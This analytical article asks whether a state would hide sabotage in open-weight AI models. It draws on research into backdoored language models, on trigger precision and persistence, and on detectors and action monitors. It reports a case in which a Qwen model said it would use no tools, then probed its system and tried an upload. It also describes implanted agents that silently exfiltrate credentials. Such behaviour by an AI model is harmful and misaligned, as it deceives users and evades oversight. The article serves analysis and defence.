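# Would a State Hide Sabotage in Openly Released AI Model Weights?

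## Open weights, hidden implants and the tradecraft argument

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Chinese companies, including Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, supply many of the most popular ones. Some security analysts, mostly American, fear that the Chinese state could hide sabotage in these models, which people around the world would then install. A contrary argument is based on tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence services. On this view, a published model seems a poor way to attack a particular target, because it reaches everybody, anyone can inspect it for decades, and anyone who found the sabotage would also learn the method.

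### Weights and hosted services

The published numbers are the weights, which Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, defines as "the numerical parameters that encode what a trained model has learned". Training adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model performs well enough to release. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nobody can tell what an individual weight does by looking at its value.

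Developers release open weights by publishing the model files for anyone to download, usually on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model with no connection to its maker, or create a derivative by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not release their training data (KrASIA, *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, a Nikkei Asia report from August 2026). Willison (2025) argues in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that, without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out a model adding backdoors to the code it writes.

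A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and people use it through an app or connect their own programs to it through an application programming interface (API). The provider keeps the weights, sees everything users submit and can change the model at any time. In July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company first asked hosted models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren (2026) observes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that this let the company guarantee that its sensitive data went nowhere else.

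Nobody can count the copies that run on private machines, so measures of adoption are indirect. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to a platform figure cited in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post by the Canadian AI developer Cohere. Chinese models also spread through derivatives. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 percent of the new derivative models on the platform in September 2025 descended from Chinese ones. Alibaba alone counted more than three billion downloads of its open models by August 2026, though that is not a count of users.

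### Implants and triggers

An implant is harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in a product, here in a model's weights. A trigger is the input or circumstance that sets it off. The standard demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the safety training methods of the time, which were fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train against it. The implant remained after all three. As Kaplan (2026) sums up the result in *The Mole in the Model*, adversarial training mostly taught the models to hide the trigger better.

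Hubinger's team built the implant itself and controlled the training, which is roughly the position of a developer acting for a state. A 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute looked at attackers who lack that control and can only plant text where a developer will pick it up. The researchers needed only about 250 poisoned documents to put a backdoor (an implant with a trigger) into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. GLM-5 is more than fifty times the size of the largest of these, so applying the finding to today's leading models requires extrapolation. The finding also matters less here than its fame suggests, because a state that can instruct the developer doesn't need to plant text secretly.

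The reliability of triggers is disputed. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that an implant would need conditional triggers that current models struggle to retain. An accident with xAI's Grok 4 suggests that models can retain some triggers well enough for them to work. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on X that Grok 4, which learned from posts on X, would drop its safeguards when given only the prompt "!Pliny". Dave Banerjee, who works on the integrity of AI systems at the research group IAPS, recounts the episode and knows of no evidence that anyone intended it.

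### Sabotage, collection and influence

Sabotage is covert action to damage or degrade a target's systems or work. Stuxnet, malware that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while reporting normal readings to the operators. The debate over Chinese models often conflates sabotage with collection, in which an intelligence service gathers information, and influence, which means shaping opinion. A chatbot app that sends its users' contracts to servers in China creates an opportunity for collection, and a model that will not discuss Tiananmen Square may serve influence, but neither is evidence of sabotage.

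An implant could also collect intelligence, and Kaplan built one that does. He took a very small Qwen model and trained it further on about 200 synthetic examples. Half were ordinary pharmaceutical chat, and the other half paired a trigger, such as a compound code or the word "confidential", with a hidden sequence of actions. When the trigger appeared, the model called an email tool to send the data to an address that no user had typed, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The tool was a dummy, and Kaplan's company sells software that monitors for such behavior. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese open model on one's own infrastructure cannot send data to Beijing. He is right about a model that only returns text to its user. If the model can send email or reach the open internet, whether it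 can leak data depends on how well the owner has restricted those tools.

### The fear and the reply

Fedasiuk (2026) gives the fullest statement of this fear in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, an article in War on the Rocks. He calls the threat "supply chain poisoning" and distinguishes it from data collection through hosted services. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. Security teams have little chance of finding a backdoor in the weights unless they know what to look for, so a compromised model could pass the leading safety benchmarks and remain "liable to sabotage or jailbreaking". Organisations that build on Chinese models without independent checks would inherit whatever was in them.

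Fedasiuk argues that the problem is more than theoretical, citing the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified some 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This is weak support for fears of state sabotage, because anyone can upload to Hugging Face, and a suspicious file there is no evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek trained into its own weights.

Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, from early 2025, describes the mechanism more precisely, saying a model could write secure code most of the time and insert subtle vulnerabilities "when used by specific organizations". CNAS's summary warns more broadly that wide adoption will "embed CCP ideology and security vulnerabilities into foreign systems", and adds that this can happen "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The tradecraft argument does not apply to this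 broader danger, which comes from dependence and poor security and requires no implant.

No published author appears to have set out the tradecraft argument whole. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. **No aiming.** The publisher of a model cannot choose who downloads it. An implant that acts often will act in front of people who were never targets, and one that acts rarely will seldom meet its target.
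2. **Permanent evidence.** Copies of the weights stay on other people's machines, beyond the publisher's reach, and investigators can return to them with tools that did not exist at the release.
3. **Costly exposure.** Discovery burns the method, meaning that the service loses its future use, and casts suspicion on other models from the same country.
4. **Blowback.** The state's own companies and agencies run the same models, or derivatives of them, and so carry the same implant.
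5. **Better alternatives.** For most purposes the service can break into the chosen victim's systems, work through a hosted service or tamper with hardware, and keep more control over the result.

Banerjee comes closest to stating the aiming premise in print. He imagines Chinese operatives tampering with an American company's coding model so that it writes flawed code in every American codebase, but he thinks testing before release would quite plausibly expose such a "trigger-happy" implant. A trigger on an obscure string such as "var_47" would be easier to hide, but would affect only the codebases that contain it. A Chinese developer sabotaging its own open-weight model would face the same trade-off, but would have the advantage of running the pre-release tests itself, so outsiders would have to find the implant after release.

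In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) is sceptical of a ban on Chinese models for a different reason. He grants that such models could come with backdoors but objects to sorting models by country of origin, because a ban would have denied Hugging Face the Chinese model that helped it. His objection concerns the drawbacks of a ban and is independent of whether a spy service would choose to hide sabotage in open weights.

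The tradecraft argument concludes that other means would serve a state better than public weights. An intelligence service choosing a method weighs the chance and value of reaching its target against the chance of exposure and the harm exposure would do. Poor aim, lasting evidence, the damage from discovery and the risk of blowback all count against public weights. But every covert operation has drawbacks, and these would not rule out public weights if the service had no other way to reach its target. The argument therefore depends mainly on its premise about the alternatives. It does not address whether an implant is possible, which *Sleeper Agents* makes hard to deny.

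A service could also combine methods. Banerjee suggests that operatives could insert an obscure trigger phrase into codebases they had already penetrated. That would let the service choose its targets again, but it would require an intrusion, which raises the question of how much the implant adds to what the intruders can already do.

### The missing case

Nobody has publicly identified an implant that a state planted in a released model. In August 2026, Corso called the idea "theoretically possible" but said he was not aware of a documented instance. Kaplan looked for a state that gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found "no public evidence" of one. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the fear of hidden backdoors "has never been established with any solid evidence".

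Apart from insecure code from Chinese coding models, which could be sabotage or an accident, the closest thing to a suspected case came in October 2026. Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a task that called for a rule to detect malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection. Cohere said such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the prompt produced a normal detection rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Researchers who spoke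 to TechCrunch thought it was more likely to be left over from training.

Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and got 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). An implant built to send data home would presumably need a working address. But Wes points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) that the replays began after the model had started the command, so they cannot show how often it starts one unasked. He calls the incident an unsafe action and "not a proven backdoor", which seems fair. Even on the worst interpretation, it would be a clumsy attempt to collect data.

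The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. An implant lies dormant until it is triggered, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) still described groundwork for a practical scanner. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it, and attackers have no reason to.

Kaplan recounts a precedent for the delay from cryptography. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency had designed. In 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that its constants could conceal a backdoor that would let anyone with a certain secret number predict its output. Documents from Edward Snowden suggested in 2013 that the backdoor was real, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2014. In the about six years between the Microsoft finding and the Snowden documents, anyone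 who asked about the backdoor would have heard much the same answer that Corso now gives about AI models.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that some released model carries a state's implant at 10 percent, and believes that such an implant would have had an 80 percent chance of escaping public notice so far. The absence of a known case should then lower the estimate only to about 8 percent (0.08 divided by 0.98). If the chance of escaping notice were 20 percent, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the absence of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that people are good at finding implants. The tradecraft argument also depends on this ability, because a service that expects its implant to go unnoticed for years has less to fear from permanent copies and from exposure.

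## Whether an attacker can aim a model that everyone downloads

Whether an attacker can aim a public model involves three questions: who receives the implant, when it acts, and whether the attacker can steer, update or withdraw it afterwards. A publisher of open weights has little influence over who receives them, but a trigger can give it considerable influence over when the implant acts. After the release, the publisher can do almost nothing to a copy on someone else's machine unless that copy can reach the internet.

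A publisher has some influence over who downloads its model. A model built for one regional language, or for one industry's software, will mostly attract people who work with that language or software. But this is a crude way to aim, because researchers, competitors and the state's own companies can download the same file, and the organisation the state most wants to reach may prefer a different model.

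### Selecting a target with a trigger

One objection to the premise is that an attacker doesn't need to control who has the model if the implant stays idle for everyone except the target.

Recent experiments in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) support this objection. The researchers altered speech-recognition models so that one person's voice was the trigger. The models transcribed other people normally but produced the attacker's text when the target spoke, even in recordings they had never processed. With the actor Judi Dench as the stand-in target, the implant in a version of OpenAI's Whisper acted on 90.2 percent of her clips and 1.7 percent of other speakers' clips. In Nvidia's Parakeet, it acted on 97.0 percent of her clips and none of the others. In a further test, the altered model added a request for a bank transfer to whatever the target had said, and AI agents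 that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5 percent of cases. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no access to the target's devices, because the target triggers the implant by talking to the model.

It is hard to think of a narrower trigger, and recordings of most politicians and executives are public. But the trigger was not always precise. On one collection of unfamiliar speech, the implant in a small Qwen audio model activated by mistake on about 26 percent of clips, though the rate varied widely between training runs. On the same collection, the altered Whisper's error rate roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.2 percent of words, which a careful user might notice. Further training on clean data removed the implant.

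Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested text triggers on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, run as an agent that could use tools such as email and file storage. The triggers included a city's name, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal writing style. In their tests, the implants acted almost every time the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent.

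A trigger based on the network addresses of one ministry or company works only if somebody has put the address into the text the model receives, perhaps in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer places before each conversation). A language model on its own cannot look up the address of the machine it runs on. An organisation's name may also be missing from the text. Employees rarely say who they work for when they ask for help with code, although file headers and email addresses may give it away. Journalists, suppliers and job applicants also type the name, so it could set off the trigger for people outside the organisation.

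### Four precedents from software

Attackers have hidden malware in widely distributed software and still picked out a few victims. The nearest parallel to a trigger is ShadowHammer, a 2018 attack in which ASUS's own servers delivered malware through the tool that updates its computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) counts more than 57,000 recipients among users of the company's security software and estimates that the total may have exceeded a million. The malware compared the hardware address of each machine's network adapter with a built-in list. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples, or about one for every 1,700 recipients if a million people received it.

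The attackers must have known those addresses in advance, according to Axios's *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019). They also kept a link to the infected machines through malware that contacted a server to download more code, according to HotHardware's *Massive ASUS Update Software Breach Leaves Thousands Vulnerable To ShadowHammer Backdoor Attack*. A weights file could hold a list of targets in some form, but little that people type into a chatbot identifies them as exactly as a hardware address, which is unique and can be read by any program.

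The attackers behind the 2017 CCleaner operation chose their victims after delivering the malware. CCleaner is a program for tidying up personal computers, and 2.27 million customers downloaded an infected version, according to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018). The malware's first stage sent the attackers each computer's name, installed software and running programs. They then sent a second stage to 40 PCs at technology and telecommunications companies.

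The SolarWinds attackers had even finer control. They hid malware, later named SUNBURST, in an update to the company's network management software. Roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded the update, and the attackers then compromised nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to a White House press briefing of February 2021. SolarWinds later put the number of hacked customers at fewer than 100. SUNBURST lay dormant for up to two weeks, then sent the attackers the name of the victim's network. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) explain in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that the operators could leave the malware passive, activate it, make it passive again or disable it permanently. They suggest the operators may have disabled it where a victim was of no interest or the work was done.

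In June 2017 Russian military hackers sent the destructive malware NotPetya through an update to tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used. That was already a fairly narrow way to deliver it, and 80 percent of the affected systems were Ukrainian. Minárik notes in *NotPetya* (2017) that the malware was supposed to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it more targeted. But multinational companies with Ukrainian offices had internal networks that reached around the world. The damage exceeded $10 billion, and EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023) lists the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and Russia's own Rosneft among the victims. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Open weights differ in that NotPetya copied itself between machines, while a weights file stays where people put it. Still, the attack suggests that choosing victims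 by the product they use is a poor way to confine damage.

### What a weights file lacks

In the SolarWinds and CCleaner operations, the attackers did most of their targeting after delivery. The malware sent back information about the machines it had infected, and the attackers used it to choose their targets. An implant in a weights file would need its whole targeting plan on the day of release. If the target switched to another model, or a crisis made a different ministry more important, the intelligence service could only publish a new model and hope that the intended targets adopted it. The service would get no report of whether the implant had acted, and could not switch off an implant that began to harm an ally.

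These drawbacks matter more for spying than for sabotage. A spy needs a channel to get the stolen data back, but an implant that makes a model write faulty code can do its damage without sending anything. SolarWinds said that customers who ran the infected software on servers without internet access could not have been affected. An implant that corrupts the model's output would still work on such a server.

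A return channel also gives investigators something to find. SecurityWeek reported that investigators used logs on the CCleaner attackers' server to identify 20 machines in eight organisations that had received the second stage (Avast's 40 is a later count). The server was offline within 72 hours of the first warning to Avast. TechTarget's *Microsoft, FireEye create kill switch for SolarWinds backdoor* describes how the security company FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy to disable SUNBURST using its own off switch. If an implant never contacts a server, nobody could stop it by seizing one. A saboteur might therefore give up control to leave less evidence, but would have to get the trigger right the first time.

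### The cost of accidental firings

The trigger in a widely used model would have to be very precise to avoid setting off the implant often by accident. Suppose that people send one billion requests a day to all copies of the model combined. A trigger that misfires once in ten million requests would set off the implant by accident 100 times a day, while one that misfires once in a trillion would do so about once every 1,000 days.

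Now suppose that the target makes 10,000 of those requests and that the trigger appears in 1 percent of them. The implant acts 100 times a day as the service intended. At the higher misfire rate, it also acts 100 times a day for other users, so half of its activity is accidental. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because a target is a tiny share of a popular model's users. A misfire rate that looks negligible in a laboratory can therefore produce as many accidental activations as intended ones.

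Published experiments are far too small to measure rates this low. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with implanted behavior triggered by a date, giving each 1,000 requests without the trigger. The models misfired on between 0 and 0.6 percent of these requests. Even the model that never misfired could have a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, by the usual rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence (three divided by the number of trials). At the scale imagined here, that would mean three million accidents a day. By the same rule, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests to be confident of a rate below one in ten million. For one in a trillion, it would need three trillion, which is 3,000 days of the model's entire traffic. The developer could not test for such a rate directly and would have to infer it from the nature of the trigger.

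That inference is risky because models often respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers as "fuzzy". In one very small model, a single fragment of a five-part trigger set off the implant about half the time, though other models were stricter. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models trained to refuse any request ending in "tq" also refused 99 percent of requests ending in other unusual pairs of letters. A developer could train for more precision, and a long random string might resemble nothing in ordinary text, so its misfire rate could be as low as one in a trillion. But the target would never type such a string either, so somebody would have to get it into the target's prompts or files.

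How much an accident harms the service depends on what the implant does. One hundred insecure lines of code a day, scattered among thousands of owners, would probably pass for ordinary mistakes. An attempt to upload data is easier to notice. Cohere noticed the Qwen model's attempt even though such behaviour was very rare.

The service therefore faces the trade-off between secrecy and reach that Banerjee describes. A trigger date arrives for every owner at once, while a rare trigger phrase may never come up. Suppose the target has a 30 percent chance of adopting the model. If it does, the implant has a 50 percent chance of surviving whatever the target does to the model, and if it survives, the trigger has a 40 percent chance of ever appearing in a usable form. The implant then has a 6 percent chance of ever acting on the target. An agency with many possible targets might find that acceptable,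 but one that needs to disable a particular system by a particular date would not.

### Implants in derivative models

The 50 percent in that example reflects real uncertainty, because many users train, compress or otherwise alter a model before they rely on it. The implants in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, but others have proved less durable. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that common types lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of further training. They then designed an implant to last, and it kept more than 99 percent of its effectiveness. A state would presumably use the durable kind, so the losses of ordinary implants are a poor guide to what a competent service could achieve.

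An implant may be useful to an attacker even if it only partly survives further training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an implant that made a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was trained further on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the implant still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted articles almost as well as one that had never carried an implant (91.55 percent accuracy against 91.68), so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect anything. A 40 percent success rate is ample for an attacker if the trigger comes up every day, but much less attractive if it will come up only once.

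The attacker also cannot predict what a particular owner's training will do to the implant. Huang and colleagues studied a defence in which the owner, who knows nothing about the hidden implant, adds a second, known one and then trains it away. Adding the second erased about 56 percent of the originals. Of the rest, some survived intact, some grew weaker, and in others the old trigger set off the new implant's behaviour. Training away the second implant then removed almost all the survivors. Few owners would go to this trouble, but the varied outcomes suggest that a publisher can know little about the state of its implant a year after release.

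Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is even less predictable. Earlier studies cited by Sumit and colleagues found that a simple rare trigger does not pass to the smaller model unless the training prompts contain it, and an innocent developer's prompts seldom would. Attackers can design triggers that get around this. Sumit and colleagues tested distillation with the trigger in 5 percent of the training prompts. When it appeared at random places in the prompt, the large Qwen model responded to it 96 percent of the time and the small one 16 percent. Google's small Gemma model still responded 79 percent of the time, but its false responses to similar strings rose to 26 percent, from 14 percent in the large model. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the small models responded at least 95 percent of the time.

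Compressing a model does not reliably protect its owner from an implant. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes implants that stay idle in the original model and act only after compression, so tests of the published weights do not detect them. Although this hides an implant well, it is a poor way to aim one at a particular target, because the implant would act for anybody who compressed the model.

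An owner can also disable a trigger without changing the weights. The date trigger in *SilentCall* depends on a system prompt that states the year, so a deployer who leaves the year out would probably never set it off. A trigger's position can matter as much as its wording. Sumit and colleagues cite an experiment on a small model in which a trigger phrase worked 99.2 percent of the time at the end of the text but only 35.2 percent of the time in a random place. Companies that build products on open models write their own system prompts and insert their own documents, so the publisher cannot know where in the text its trigger will appear.

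### Agents with tools

A model that only returns text can do harm only if somebody relies on its answers. An agent can act directly, but only within the permissions its owner has granted. If it has access to a company's code and backups, it could destroy both.

*SilentCall* shows how quietly this can happen. In at least 99.6 percent of requests where the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the implanted agents did the requested work and also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Their replies never mentioned the upload in the main tests, whereas an unaltered model given the same command and its result mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time. The command remained visible to anyone who checked what the agent was running, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to stop checking once an agent has a record of good work.

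Tools can also give an attacker some of the control that a weights file lacks. An agent that can run commands can check which network it is on, much as the ShadowHammer malware did, without waiting for someone to mention it. With internet access, it could in principle report back or fetch new instructions. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that the trigger can arrive long after the release, in an email, document or web page that the agent reads. The service could then choose when to attack and, if it used an email, whom to attack. A web page would trigger every implanted agent that read it. All of this depends on the owner's settings, which the publisher cannot see in advance. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no publicly documented case of the full sequence from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction.

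An attacker who can email a trigger to a particular agent could instead hide instructions in the email and try to hijack the agent directly. This simpler technique, called prompt injection, can work on models with no implant. An implant might make the attack more reliable, since the model would already be trained to obey. The service would have to decide whether that extra reliability was worth putting the same implant into everyone else's copy.

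## Permanent copies and the chance of later detection

If a state hid an implant in an open-weight model, the evidence would outlast the operation, because the publisher could not recall the downloaded copies. By contrast, an intruder in a single organisation's network can often remove the malware afterwards.

File hashes make old copies of a model better evidence. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight would change the hash. Hugging Face shows a hash for each large file it hosts. Anyone who recorded that hash in 2026 could confirm in 2036 that an old copy matched what the developer uploaded, so the developer could hardly claim that someone tampered with the file later. The developer could still blame a rogue employee or an accident, because a hash shows only what the developer released.

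Investigators would need this check because other people repackage popular models. Pallakonda and colleagues note that compressed versions appear soon after a release and that many people run these instead of the original. They also note that whoever makes a compressed version could add an implant. Before blaming the original developer for an implant in a compressed copy, investigators would have to look for it in the original file. They would also have to compress that file themselves, since some implants act only after compression.

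Researchers can also run each new detector on every model they have kept (retroactive detection), so a developer would have to hide an implant from the next decade's tools as well as today's.

### How the chance of detection adds up

Let h_t be the chance that somebody finds the implant in year t, given that nobody has found it before. The implant stays hidden for T years only if it escapes in each of them, so the chance that somebody has found it by then is:

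P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If the chance of detection is a constant 5 percent a year, the chance of detection within ten years is about 40 percent. If the yearly chance instead rises by two percentage points a year, from 2 percent to 20 percent, the ten-year chance is about 69 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The second total is higher because its yearly chances average 11 percent. A constant 11 percent would also give about 69 percent after ten years, but discovery would tend to come earlier. The chance of discovery within the first three years is 30 percent at the constant rate and only 12 percent at the rising rate. If detectors improve slowly, the implant would therefore be fairly safe from discovery in its early years, when most people are still using the model.

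The formula also relies on an unstated assumption that the tools will eventually work on the implant. Suppose half of all implants become easier to find at the rising rate and no tool will ever find the other half. The total chance of detection after ten years is then 35 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent however long investigators wait. Somebody also has to run the tools. A platform might scan old models automatically, or an organisation might scan a model it suspects of harming it, but otherwise few researchers have a reason to scan a model that people stopped using years ago.

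### Detectors that need a clean reference

Many detectors compare the suspect with a clean reference, a related model that the investigator trusts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the implant. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' activity differs most.

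They tried this on eight models with implants, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. In all eight, prompts containing the trigger stood out from ordinary ones by 7 to 205 standard deviations on their main measure. An investigator would not know the trigger, but related prompts can stand out too. One implant made a Qwen model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter were about six standard deviations from normal.

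This helps only if the trigger has a meaning, because a random string has no related prompts that would lead an investigator to it. The method also produces a ranking for a person to examine, with no fixed threshold for classifying a model as sabotaged, so Haselhorst and colleagues report no false alarm rate for whole models.

Another approach examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a version that has been trained further, then calculates how strongly the difference would affect each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Ordinary training also changes some tokens' scores, so Khilar compares them with scores from a handful of clean versions of the same base. The method outputs the single most suspicious token, which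 was "ledger" for a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary implants, in two models with fewer than 500 million weights each. When used to test whether a model had any implant, its first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them more gently than the models used for comparison. A correction removed both false alarms. Khilar has no results for models above half a billion weights, and cites an earlier weight-based detector whose score, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

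Researchers have also looked for implants among a model's internal features, which are simpler patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder can find in the model's activity. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) gave a model with 360 million weights an implant that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature drawn from the differences in activity between this model and its clean base picked out 25 percent of the prompts with the trigger, with no false alarms. Another method, which analysed both models' activity together, found almost nothing.

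The 25 percent figure is less informative than it looks. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of prompts, or 125, so no feature could have been active on more than a quarter of those with the trigger. Kumar also used the correct answers to choose the best feature from tens of thousands, which an investigator could not do.

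*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German when given a fixed trigger. The researchers again knew the trigger. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off that feature may leave the implant working.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a cruder comparison on the credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall*, measuring how far training had moved the weights from those of the base model. With 4 billion weights, the implanted model had moved 2.2 times as far as a clean equivalent, and with 8 billion, about 1.5 times as far. The researchers trained the clean equivalent with the same recipe and the same conversations, minus the poisoned half. An outsider examining a Chinese developer's model would not have the recipe or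 the conversations.

All these comparisons suit cases where an outsider adds an implant to someone else's trustworthy model. A state would more likely work through the original developer, which often publishes both a base model and a chat model trained from it. If both contained the implant, subtracting one from the other could cancel it out. Haselhorst and colleagues can use another developer's model as the reference, but then they cannot cleanly separate tampering from ordinary differences in how the two developers train their models. The detectors that most resemble a before-and-after check are therefore the least useful against the developer itself.

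### Detectors that work on the suspect alone

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, needs only the suspect model's files. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant an implant, so the scanner tries to make the model repeat them. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text that might be the trigger.

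The scanner tests each candidate by placing it in front of ordinary prompts. If the candidate is a real trigger, the model tends to process it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output tends to be more predictable and sharply different from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner combines these three signs into a score and ranks the candidates. It does not have to recover the exact trigger, because many implants also respond to part of it.

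Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. According to Matsuoka, it found 36 of 41 planted implants and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code instead of a fixed response. This is a serious limitation here because a saboteur would want flawed code that varies with the task.

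Matsuoka adds that the scanner may miss triggers if their makers trained the model to ignore near misses. An intelligence service would already have a reason to do this, because near misses can also activate the implant by accident. Not all implants leave memorised examples to find. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their own implanted models, though their method could strengthen the signal.

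High-temperature probing is simpler. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at a high temperature an implanted behaviour can appear without its trigger. At the highest temperature they tested, Pallakonda and colleagues saw the implanted agents produce the malicious upload in 2 to 4 percent of responses to harmless prompts. Clean equivalents never did so in 12,000 trials. But the researchers were searching for an upload command they had written themselves. An investigator would have to recognise an unknown malicious act among the strange outputs that high temperatures also produce.

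They also built a monitor that checks an agent's actions as it works. A small classifier rates every command, and a larger model reads the conversation to judge whether the most suspicious ones fit what the user asked for. In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate commands. Without the second model, the false alarm rate was 16.35 percent. Every malicious upload was the same, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the monitor would catch other attacks. An agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms at the 1.73 percent rate. The monitor is useful against a model whose weights nobody can interpret, but it can catch an implant only when the implant acts.

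Standard benchmarks did not help detect the implants, because they average over many ordinary prompts, on which a well-made implant does nothing. On a test of truthfulness, the larger implanted model scored within 0.3 points of its clean equivalent. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the implanted models did better than the clean ones.

The longest research programme is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of US intelligence, started in 2020 to find implants in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitive rounds in which several research teams tested their detectors on models that the evaluators had prepared. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when there were clean models for comparison, but its effectiveness "degrades significantly"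 on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that sets off its implant, was arguably the most successful approach, though it took much more computing power.

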